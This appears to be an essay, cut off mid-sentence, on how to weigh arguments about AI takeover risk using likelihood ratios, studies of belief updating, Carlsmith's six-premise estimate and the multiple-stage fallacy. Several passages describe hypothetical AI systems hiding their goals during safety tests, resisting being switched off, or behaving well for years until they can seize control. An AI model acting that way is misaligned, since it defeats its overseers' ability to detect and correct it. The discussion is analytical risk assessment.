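When evidence is weak, its likelihood ratio r is close to 1, and it changes a credence p by roughly p × (1 − p) × (r − 1). The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a credence of 50% but only 0.0099 at 99%, so a weak argument moves a person at 99% about 1/25 as many percentage points as a person at 50%. The product is the same at 1% as at 99%, so a sceptic who goes from 1% to 2% after reading a book about AI risk may have taken it as seriously as an undecided reader who goes from 50% to 67%.

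Expecting a bigger drop from a confident person can mean expecting them to make a mistake. To go from 99% to 90% confidence that humans will lose control, they would have to treat the objection as 11 times more probable if humans keep control than if they don't, which is about 3.5 bits of evidence. But someone who ignores every objection will also keep saying "99%", and a listener can't tell that person from a careful one by whole percentages. Asking for odds makes a small change easier to see, such as a move from 99:1 to about 50:1.

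### When a failed argument counts against its conclusion

When an argument for AI takeover risk fails, a listener can return to the credence they held before hearing it. It is harder to say whether they should become less worried than they were before, and this question was central to a dispute about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and thought it did not justify its authors' near-certainty. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He called it "insane" to criticise an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since "that’s a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves".

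Suppose someone living before telescopes claims that the planets are worlds with moons, and supports this with a convoluted philosophical argument. A listener who thought the claim was 1% likely before hearing the argument, and still does afterward, should attribute their disbelief to their low prior. The weak argument gives them no additional reason to doubt the moons. This example was a reply to a reader who objected that having too little evidence for an idea sounds like a problem with the idea.

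The example works because it is set before telescopes, when nobody could have had good evidence of moons around Venus whether or not there were any. The lack of evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1. Once astronomers had telescopes good enough to see any large moon around Venus, not finding one became strong evidence that there wasn't one. A missing or failed argument counts against a claim only if people would be more likely to find a better argument if the claim were true than if it were false.

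The reader then made a stronger objection, that an author who writes a whole book will collect the best arguments, so the book's failure to convince should count against its thesis. The defence accepted that it can, when the thesis implies that compelling evidence should be available, and asked what the update would look like in Bayesian terms. To use invented numbers, a reader might start at 13% and expect a 60% chance that a short popular book would leave them unconvinced if the thesis is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. Finding the book unconvincing then has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or two-thirds, and lowers their estimate to about 9%. If any competent book could demonstrate the thesis were it true, they might expect only a 10% chance of being left unconvinced in that case. The ratio would then be one-ninth, and their estimate would fall below 2%.

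A reader who would have been moved by a better book should also update somewhat on a weak one. On the 60% and 90% figures, a convincing book would have raised this reader's probability from 13% to 37%. By conservation of expected evidence, an unconvincing book must lower it, though by less, because the reader expected to be unconvinced. Harms is right that a weak case is a poor reason for strong disbelief, but he overstates the point if he means that it is never a reason to lower one's probability.

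The participants disagreed about how strong a case the book should have made. Harms describes it as a deliberately short introduction for the public, and thinks no single book on a controversial topic should leave a reader extremely confident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Harms's *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replied that, given the book's title, readers can fairly expect it to at least try to explain why extinction is nearly certain. Both points seem right, but they bear on different claims. A disappointing book is good evidence against the claim that the case for near-certain extinction is simple and overwhelming, because if such a case existed, the book would surely have included it. It is much weaker evidence against a 10% risk, which could easily be real even if nobody could demonstrate it in a short book.

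One person replying to Zoellner observed that most arguments for almost anything are bad, whether or not the conclusion is true. The existence of many bad arguments for takeover is therefore almost no evidence about whether it will happen. Someone else suggested that the best arguments for doom describe how to build a dangerous AI, so the people who know them keep quiet. If so, the lack of strong public arguments is weaker evidence against takeover than it seems. But people could say this just as easily if no such arguments existed, so the suggestion doesn't raise the probability of takeover.

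The same test applies to evidence on the pessimists' side. Harms says that his pessimism, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, comes from years of looking hard for solutions to the alignment problem and finding none. A failed search counts in favour of takeover only to the extent that a solution should have turned up by now if people were going to find one in time. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that researchers will or won't solve alignment in time, and that if they will, there is still a 50% chance that they would have nothing convincing to show today. The failures so far are then at most twice as likely if researchers won't solve it in time as if they will, which raises the chance of no solution from 50% to at most 67%. To reach 99%, the person would have to think that if researchers were going to succeed in time, there was about a 99% chance that they would have a convincing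 solution already. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that plenty of capable researchers also know of no alignment proposal that they think will work, but don't conclude that disaster is 99% likely, so Yudkowsky must be relying on something else as well.

Refuting a popular sceptics' argument that AI will stay under control should increase worry only if we would expect a better argument to exist in a world where humans keep control. People manage plenty of technologies safely without anyone having proved in advance that they would, so the increase is usually small.

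### How people respond to weak and strong evidence

Weak evidence for a claim can make people less confident in it, even when they have no good reason to be. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011), in *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, gave some participants one weak reason to expect that a public policy would achieve its aim, and gave others no reason at all. Those who got the weak reason rated success as less likely, although people asked separately agreed that the reason supported it. A further experiment ruled out the explanation that participants took the weak reason as a sign that nobody had a stronger one. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that people focus on the weak cause they are given and neglect the others. Similarly, a poor article about one route to AI takeover could leave a reader reassured because they stopped thinking about the other routes.

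More often, people move in the right direction by the wrong amount. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) measured this error with playing cards. A computer picked one of two decks at random, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. In each of 12 rounds, 500 participants each saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and stated the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers changed the mix of suits to vary a card's likelihood ratio from about 1.02 to about 20. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out.

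Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and on average people treated stronger evidence as stronger. But they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They went from overreacting to underreacting at the point where a card had a 64% chance of showing the suit more common in its deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people react too little to evidence, but Augenblick and colleagues point out that those experiments had hardly ever used evidence this weak.

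They found that people behave on average as if evidence of strength S had strength 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies this curve to someone who starts at 50%.

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct new credence | Typical new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.05 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 66.7% | 66.1% |
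| 10 | 5.3 | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95.2% | 88.4% |

People judge evidence worth one bit (a likelihood ratio of 2) almost correctly. The error on a single very weak argument is harmless, at about a percentage point or less, but these errors could add up for someone who hears dozens of such arguments. The error on strong evidence is larger. Someone who starts at 50% and treats a likelihood ratio of 20 as 7.6 ends up at 88% instead of above 95%.

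Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people can tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. On this account, people know their estimate is rough and shift it toward a moderate strength, so they overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger in people whose answers were more erratic, in people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds. When the two decks were identical and the card was therefore uninformative, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people can recognise a ratio of 1 even though they have trouble with a ratio of 1.04.

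The result held outside the card game. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning at various moments of an imaginary game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which matter little, and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices on betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. The prices of bets on the S&P 500 share index moved too much in response to daily news when the outcome was months away, but in the last two weeks they no longer moved too much, or moved too little.

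Augenblick and colleagues used a consequence of Bayes' rule to detect this without knowing the correct probabilities. If someone's credence is p, the squares of its changes should add up, on average, to the fall in p × (1 − p) over the same period. Anyone who keeps a record of their own p(doom) can apply the test. For someone at 10%, p × (1 − p) is 0.09, and it will fall to 0 when the question is settled, so their squared changes until then should add up to 0.09 on average. Each swing from 10% to 20% and back adds 0.02. After five such swings, the total is 0.10, but the person is still at 10% and p × (1 − p) hasn't fallen. This could be bad luck or overreaction to the news.

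AI takeover resembles the distant share price more than the last minutes of a basketball game, which suggests that people will tend to overreact to each week's AI news. This assumes they agree on whether the news is evidence for or against a takeover, and often they don't. When a laboratory announces that it caught its own system misbehaving, one reader may conclude that the system is dangerous and another that the testing works. Augenblick and colleagues expect people who are unsure how to interpret the news to react too little. They also note that people may ignore very weak evidence, as Zoellner deliberately does with arguments he considers bad.

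The pattern has other exceptions. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as in the card game. People who neglect several can overreact to both. An argument about AI has many features to neglect, including how often similar arguments have been wrong before and how many of its premises the reader had already accepted. A reader impressed by a strong argument therefore can't assume that they are still underrating it.

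People also differ a good deal in how they update. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested for many updating errors in a single experiment and found all of them, in mixtures that varied from person to person. Optimism and pessimism were among the main drivers. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore make opposite mistakes about the same weak argument for takeover, even though the average reader gives it slightly too much weight.

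Taking back an update also seems harder than making one. Augenblick and colleagues cite an experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2024), whose participants underreacted to strong evidence and underreacted even more to its retraction. People may therefore stay too worried about AI takeover after an argument for the risk fails, or too relaxed after an argument for safety does. Writing down their credence before hearing an argument gives them a figure to return to.

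In the experiments in *Weighting Models*, participants who had to weigh competing explanations of data often grew more confident of a conclusion regardless of what the data were. This violates conservation of expected evidence. Someone who grew more worried about AI whether a system passed or failed a safety test would be making the same mistake. People can catch it by writing down, before seeing a result, how far each possible outcome would move their view.

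## Adding up several weak arguments

Zoellner counted all the weak arguments for doom together as one bit of evidence. If five of them made separate points worth one bit each, they would raise a person's probability of doom from 13% to 83%. The combined weight of several weak arguments therefore depends heavily on how much they overlap.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

When the woman outside her friend's house saw the kitchen light, which had a likelihood ratio of 3, she became 43% confident that he was home, up from 20%. Suppose she then notices that the living-room light is on too. This light is on during 90% of the evenings he is home and 30% of the evenings he is out. If he forgets each light independently, the living-room light also has a ratio of 3, and her credence rises to 69%. But people who forget one light often forget the other. If he also leaves the living-room light on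 60% of the time when he goes out and leaves the kitchen light on, its ratio is only 90/60, or 1.5, and her credence rises to 53%. If one switch works both lights, the ratio is 1 and her credence stays at 43%.

For any two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, the combined likelihood ratio is

P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not-H) = [P(E1 | H) / P(E1 | not-H)] × [P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not-H and E1)]

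The last bracket is the likelihood ratio of E2 for someone who already knows E1. It equals E2's ordinary ratio if E1 and E2 are conditionally independent, which means that someone who knew whether H was true would learn nothing about E2 from E1. The lights can meet this condition and still tend to be on together, because each is more likely to be on when he is home.

The table applies the rule to five arguments for AI takeover, each with a ratio of 2 when taken alone.

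| How the arguments relate | Combined ratio | A credence of 13% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 32 | 83% |
| Each after the first adds a ratio of 1.5 | 10.1 | 60% |
| Each after the first adds a ratio of 1.2 | 4.1 | 38% |
| All five restate one argument | 2 | 23% |

Two people could agree on the strength of every argument in the set and still end up 60 points apart.

### What people do with two pieces of evidence

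Many people don't notice that separate pieces of evidence add up. Piccione and Rubinstein (2026), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, ask about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are conditionally independent, so a newborn who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait.

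The odds start at 1:99. A positive result on test A alone would take them to 70:30, so its likelihood ratio is 231. A positive result on test B alone would take them to 20:80, a ratio of 24.75. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 57.75 to 1. In general, if s is the share of newborns with the trait and φ1 and φ2 are the shares among those who test positive on each test, the odds after two positive results are

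[(1 − s) / s] × [φ1 / (1 − φ1)] × [φ2 / (1 − φ2)]

The answer depends on s, which people easily overlook. If 20% of all newborns had the trait, a positive result on test B would not change the probability, so the answer would be 70%.

Piccione and Rubinstein randomly gave each of 467 students at New York University and the University of East Anglia one of five versions of this question. Most versions said the trait affected "a very small proportion" of newborns, without giving a figure. Piccione and Rubinstein took this phrase to mean at most 5%, so they counted any answer of 91% or more as correct for the original pair of tests. The table shows three versions, including one about whether undergraduates who took certain courses go on to graduate school.

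| What students did | Newborns, 70% and 20% | Newborns, 80% and 60% | Undergraduates, 70% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied the two figures | 14% | 21% | 7% |
| Averaged them | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Took the larger one | 14% | 15% | 20% |
| Answered above the larger one | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Something else | 32% | 19% | 25% |
| Correct (included in the rows above) | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Both results point the same way, so the answer should be higher than the larger figure, but only about a fifth of the students gave such an answer. In the original version, students who multiplied the two figures put the chance of the trait at 14%, lower than either test alone would suggest. In another version, students judged two different pairs of results side by side. About 60% used the same simple formula for both pairs, and none got the right answer.

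The students earned nothing for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein don't claim to measure how common each method is among people in general. They cite experiments in which people did better, for example when the probabilities were expressed in words. People who hear "likely" from two sources tend to conclude "very likely", while people who hear "60%" from two sources tend to stay at 60%.

Two weak arguments about AI do not add up to near-certainty. If they are independent and worth one bit of evidence each, they would take someone from 1% to just under 4%. The tests look weak because 20% and 70% are moderate probabilities, but going from 1% to 20% takes 4.6 bits of evidence, and going from 1% to 70% takes 7.9.

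### Checking whether arguments overlap

The survey told students that the tests were independent. A hospital could check this by running both tests on thousands of newborns and seeing whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same babies. Nobody can check arguments about AI takeover this way, but a person can ask whether refuting one argument would make the others look weaker.

Three common arguments for expecting an AI takeover are that training can produce goals nobody intended, that a system with such goals would resist being switched off, and that it could hide those goals during safety tests. All three would fail if someone showed that future AI systems will not pursue lasting goals of their own. The argument that states will stop depending on people would be less affected, because machines could replace workers and soldiers without having any goals.

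Arguments for continued human control overlap too. Sceptics say that earlier technologies did no lasting harm, that customers will reject dangerous products, and that companies will fix faults as they find them. All three arguments are weaker if a dangerous system could look safe until it was too late to correct it.

Arguments that share an assumption can move someone's confidence only so far, however many there are. Suppose that even if humans are going to keep control, there is a 20% chance that all the arguments for takeover would look this good, because they rest on the same plausible mistake. Their combined likelihood ratio can then be at most 5, so someone who starts at 13% can't get above 43%. Getting from 13% to 95% takes a ratio of 127, so a person would have to put the chance of such a shared mistake below 0.8%. A sceptic who goes from 13% to 0.01% needs a ratio of 1,494 in the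 other direction, so they must think there is less than a 0.07% chance that the reassuring arguments would look this good if AI were going to take over.

Arguments about AI are rarely independent even when their subjects differ. Many come from a small group of writers who have read one another's work. The same reader also judges all of them, so a reader who is too impressed by stories about clever machines will overrate each one.

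If two arguments pass the test, refuting one does not refute the other. *Arguments in parallel vs arguments in series* warns against refuting one bad example and rejecting the rest for that reason. But it makes one exception, for listeners who rely on the speaker's judgement. Someone who offers three good examples earns more trust than someone who offers the same three along with two bad ones.

In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, Kokotajlo (2023) says that listeners tend to average the arguments they hear, so adding a mediocre argument to a good one makes the case less persuasive. He finds this somewhat reasonable, because a bad argument suggests that the speaker's best one may have a hidden flaw, or that the speaker wants to win by any means. He gives no data, however. One reader replied that he and the people he talks to don't seem to do this, and suggested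 that listeners add arguments up but stop once the total no longer seems plausible. Averaging makes some sense for judging a speaker, but less for judging an argument that the listener has checked personally, because the speaker's other mistakes then matter much less.

People who hear weak arguments one at a time may make the opposite error. Augenblick and colleagues found that people treat a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as if it were about 1.16. If that error repeated over 20 independent arguments, someone who started at 13% would reach about 74% instead of the correct 50%.

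### Long lists

Zoellner says he can examine a single argument for AI doom on its merits, but when someone gives him a hundred, the easiest response is to ignore them and come up with a hundred for the opposite view. In the discussion under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, one commenter defended long lists by arguing that if there are dozens of independent ways for AI to cause a mass extinction, each with about a 10% chance, then the chance that at least one happens is more than 99%. Zoellner replied that there are also dozens of ways for AI to prevent one. The commenter answered that there are a thousand ways to die and a thousand ways to be cured, but everyone eventually dies.

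Zoellner and the commenter were talking about different kinds of list. Zoellner is right that the number of general reasons for worry or hope means little, because people could write a long list of them whether or not AI was going to take over. The commenter is right about lists of separate routes to disaster, where good news about one route doesn't cancel bad news about another.

A list can also be a chain in which every item has to be true. Zoellner read tailcalled's argument this way and pointed out that ten claims with a 75% chance each have only about a 5% chance of all being true. Tailcalled replied that some of the points were alternatives, so the argument didn't need all of them. Before doing any arithmetic, a reader should therefore ask what would happen to the conclusion if one item were false. The conclusion fails if the items form a chain, but if they are alternative routes, the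 risk falls only by the share that came from the false one.

The commenter's 99% figure is also correct only if the routes are independent. With a 10% chance each, it takes 44 independent routes to pass 99%. But suppose there is an 85% chance that developers learn to make AI systems reliably obedient, and that this would close every route. If they don't, each route has a two-thirds chance of leading to disaster. Each route then still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one leads to disaster is at most 15%, however many routes there are.

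Another participant objected similarly that AI would have plenty of means to kill everyone and that "the weak spot is motivation." Listing more weapons doesn't show that an AI system would want to use them. The commenter who had defended lists replied that some catastrophes don't need a motivated AI, such as a person using AI to design a virus or an AI arms race that leads to a world war. These routes are more independent of the others, but they mostly lead to catastrophes other than AI takeover, so they can't raise credence in takeover by much.

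Separate routes can also support a single step of a longer argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Harms works, argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that would each be enough. A list like this can make the step very probable, but the conclusion still depends on the other steps. If there is a 30% chance that the others are all true, raising the probability of this one from 80% to 99% raises that of the conclusion only from 24% to about 30%.

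In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) thinks that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding ruin requires "navigating a treacherous and narrow course". He puts the chance of ruin above 90%. On this view, humanity survives only if several things all go right. If survival takes ten independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of achieving all ten is about 11%. But people who get one of these things right are more likely to get the others right, so the true figure should be higher.

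A person can count points on both sides fairly by grouping the points that would fail together, estimating a likelihood ratio for each group given the groups already counted, and multiplying the ratios. Suppose twelve points for takeover fall into three groups with ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2, which multiply to 3.6. Nine points against it fall into three groups with ratios of 1/2, 1/1.5 and 1/1.1, which multiply to 1/3.3. The combined ratio is about 1.09, which raises a credence from 13% to 14%. Someone who counted only the points for takeover would reach 35%.

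*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that a measure against one danger can make another worse. For example, allowing only governments and trusted parties to use the most advanced models may prevent some disasters, but it also concentrates power. Someone who counts such restrictions as a reason for optimism should also count the harm they could do as a reason for worry.

### Cluster thinking and many weak arguments

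Some people think that combining several lines of reasoning is better than following one detailed argument, even a good one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a version of this view in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker makes a best guess about each question in a single model and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker considers several perspectives on the decision, such as a detailed calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits each one's weight according to how well it would hold up under further study.

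In his example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help people colonise space. The sequence thinker cuts the space charity's estimated value by 95% because the calculation is speculative, then by 75%, 80% and 95% for other reasons. This leaves 1/8,000 of the original estimate, while the vaccine charity's estimate is cut to a quarter. The space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily can be when the benefit is the whole future of humanity. The cluster thinker chooses the vaccine charity because it looks better from more of the perspectives they trust. They give a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better.

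Karnofsky argues that successful forecasters combine several models and don't let any one of them dominate. If one part of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the most likely explanation would be a coding error. He adds that a drunk person who has found a convincing argument for jumping from a height would do better to distrust the argument than to look for the mistake in it.

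Cluster thinking gives less support to confident scepticism about AI than it may seem to. Karnofsky defends it as a way to make better decisions, and says that people often use it without settling what they believe and that it doesn't automatically make speculative probabilities very low. Someone who can't find a flaw in the case for takeover risk might reasonably refuse to reorganise their life around it, but that doesn't justify putting the probability of takeover at 0.01%. The perspectives that cluster thinking combines can also overlap. If experts are calm about AI because earlier technologies turned out fine, their opinion and the record of technology are largely one piece of evidence.

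Karnofsky himself thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and sets out assumptions that others can challenge. He says he at first resisted several ideas, including some people's views about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later concluded that people had researched these ideas much more thoroughly than he had thought. When a listener finds no flaw in an argument but still gives it little weight, GiveWell recommends supporting its assumptions better or showing that a quite different line of reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

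Karnofsky notes that his view overlaps with that of Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee who prefers many weak arguments to one relatively strong one. Sinick had looked for a single strong argument for or against working on AI risk, but his opinion kept changing as new evidence came in. He noticed that people who relied on many weak arguments had to change their minds less often. As an example, he gave six weak arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises earnings, each with a plausible rebuttal. If each rebuttal has an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is about 1.6%.

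That calculation makes it likely that at least one argument survives, but it doesn't make the conclusion likely, because a weak argument that survives its rebuttal is still weak. If three of six arguments for AI takeover survived and each was independently worth one bit, they would raise a credence of 13% to 54%, not to 98%. Sinick was about 90% confident, less than the calculation might suggest, partly because some of his rebuttals overlapped. One critic said the arguments overlapped too. The observation that graduates in quantitative subjects earn more, for example, largely repeats the observation that finance and software jobs pay well and need quantitative skills.

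Sinick considers overlap between arguments the most serious danger. He gives the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend it, the plan looks good and talented people are joining. A bubble could explain all four. Other critics pointed out that people can easily find weak arguments for whatever they already believe, and that a few strong arguments usually provide most of the evidence. A single argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 outweighs four independent ones with a ratio of 2 each, which multiply to 16.

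Sinick suggests asking what the world would look like if a claim were true, writing down four to eight independent predictions, and only then checking them. For example, someone who expects AI takeover might predict that newer models will resist correction more often than older ones in the same tests, if they think that result would be unlikely in a world where humans keep control.

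## Judging an argument with many steps and allowing for hidden mistakes

Zoellner's figure of about 5% for a chain of ten claims, each 75% likely, is right only if learning that some of the claims are true wouldn't make the others more likely. Claims in an argument about AI are usually more closely connected than that.

Suppose a woman takes a train and then a bus to work, and each runs on time on 80% of days. If unrelated problems delay them, both are on time on 64% of days. If snow is the only thing that ever delays either of them, and it always delays both, then the bus is on time whenever the train is, and both are on time on 80% of days. When a conclusion needs A, B and C, its probability is therefore

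P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each step gets the probability it would have if all the earlier steps had turned out to be true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this rule to an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity.

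Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views. The table gives their median answers after a final round in May 2023.

| Premise, assuming that the ones above it are true | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
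| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
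| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability that Carlsmith did. But they thought that if those three were true, the remaining premises were about 50 times less likely to all be true than he did. They thought it quite possible that people will build systems that are hard to keep from seeking power, but they expected people to stop those systems in time.

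The final premise concerns how bad a takeover would be, so a person who only wants to know whether AI will take over can leave it out. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.5% and barely changes Carlsmith's, so the gap between them shrinks from about 25-fold to tenfold. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether people can correct dangerous systems already in use.

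Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides of that question. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, is far short of humanity losing control. Serious failures would probably lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or agree on bans, as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. But correction could fail if AI capabilities rise so quickly that people have no time to learn from small failures. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones, because careful companies would then fall behind. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of taking control.

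The 5% estimate changes easily. When Carlsmith used low and high probabilities for the six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. Small changes to several premises can double the product. For example, raising the first five probabilities by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, increases it from 5.1% to 10.4%.

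### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and multiplied the chances together. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

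*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, uses this case to explain an error that Yudkowsky had described. People who estimate an event's probability by breaking it into stages and multiplying the probabilities of the stages tend to get an answer that is too low. They judge a late stage by the world they expect, in which the early stages probably fail, instead of a world in which those stages have succeeded. Even people who know to condition on the earlier stages find it hard to change their estimates enough for a success they have only imagined. People using this method also avoid probabilities that sound overconfident, such as 95%, and forget that an event can happen without going through every stage. As a result, a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

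Silver's low forecast could have been reasonable in 2015, as Arbital concedes. The more likely mistake was to think that a Trump who had passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance at the next. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance at each. His chance of passing any one stage, ignoring the results of the others, is then 50%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so if he keeps passing, his chances at the six stages are 50%, 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86%. They multiply to about 8%, five times the product of six 50% chances. After four successes, he has a 68% chance of passing the last two stages, which is not far from the markets' estimate.

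The error can be larger in a longer argument. If the first of Zoellner's ten claims has a 75% chance and each of the other nine has a 95% chance given the ones before it, the ten together have a 47% chance instead of 5.6%. Someone choosing between these figures has to ask what would make the first claim true, and whether the same cause would also make the others true. Raising the later chances to 95% without being able to name such a cause would also be an error.

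Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith made the error. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% estimate lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

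Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by adding a version with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This version also gives about 5%, but it isn't an independent check because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the two versions.

Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then estimated the six premises separately and got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had made the error himself. But an eight-point drop is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%, so the number of steps probably explains only a little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. They mostly disagree about AI, and above all about how hard it is to build powerful systems that don't seek power.

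The superforecasters' answers suggest a larger effect. When they directly estimated the probability that all six premises are true, they said 1%, five times the 0.2% implied by their answers on the separate premises. Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians, since the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it comes by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The catastrophe question allowed 130 more years and didn't require the same premises, so the number of steps is only one possible reason for the higher figure.

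The fallacy can mislead both people who think takeover is unlikely and people who think it is likely. Ten steps at 50% each multiply to about 0.1%, so a sceptic can become confident that takeover is very unlikely without being confident about any single step. That sceptic should check whether a direct estimate of takeover would be anywhere near as low. Someone who bases a 95% credence in takeover on a six-step argument must think the steps are more than 99% likely on average, given the ones before.

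### Whether to stop multiplying

Arbital quotes Yudkowsky as advising people to give up multiplying stages altogether, because "It's a doomed methodology." This goes too far, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, and someone who refuses to use it can still make mistakes about the steps, which are then harder to see.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps it requires. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that doctors will one day revive people frozen at death. Kaufman answered that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and knew of no likely route to revival that his list left out. He had also wanted the answer to be high, and had decided before he started what probability would persuade him to sign up.

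He adds that businesses routinely use the method to estimate what share of people will complete every step leading to a purchase. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. This is only partly encouraging, because businesses can count how many customers complete each step, which nobody can do for AI takeover. But two cases, Trump's nomination and Kaufman's own estimate, are too few to show that the method usually fails.

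Kaufman concedes that people are drawn toward middling numbers and recommends checking estimates for inconsistencies. Someone might put the chance of a war at 50%, but also give 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. Unless they think that one war would always bring the other, the last two estimates imply that the chance of a war is above 50%. Kaufman made a similar mistake in the first version of his own estimate, which had so many categories for unspecified failures that together they came to 75%.

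Soares suggests a different check, describing survival as a chain of steps too. In his illustration, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone who assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. These aren't his own figures, but they show how multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make survival look unlikely, just as it can for catastrophe.

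Carlsmith found this helpful, but he replied that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three were missing. For example, a less competent group of researchers might still solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival in that case were 30%, the overall chance would be 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%. Multiplying only the three numbers leaves out this 30% estimate, which matters as much as they do.

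### Telling a needed premise from a detail

Carlsmith replied more broadly to Soares that some claims really are conjunctions. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right response is to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. Other arguments only look like conjunctions because the speaker has added details. He thinks separating an argument into its real parts takes judgement.

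The test for long lists, asking what would happen to the conclusion if one item were false, works here too. For a step S and a conclusion X,

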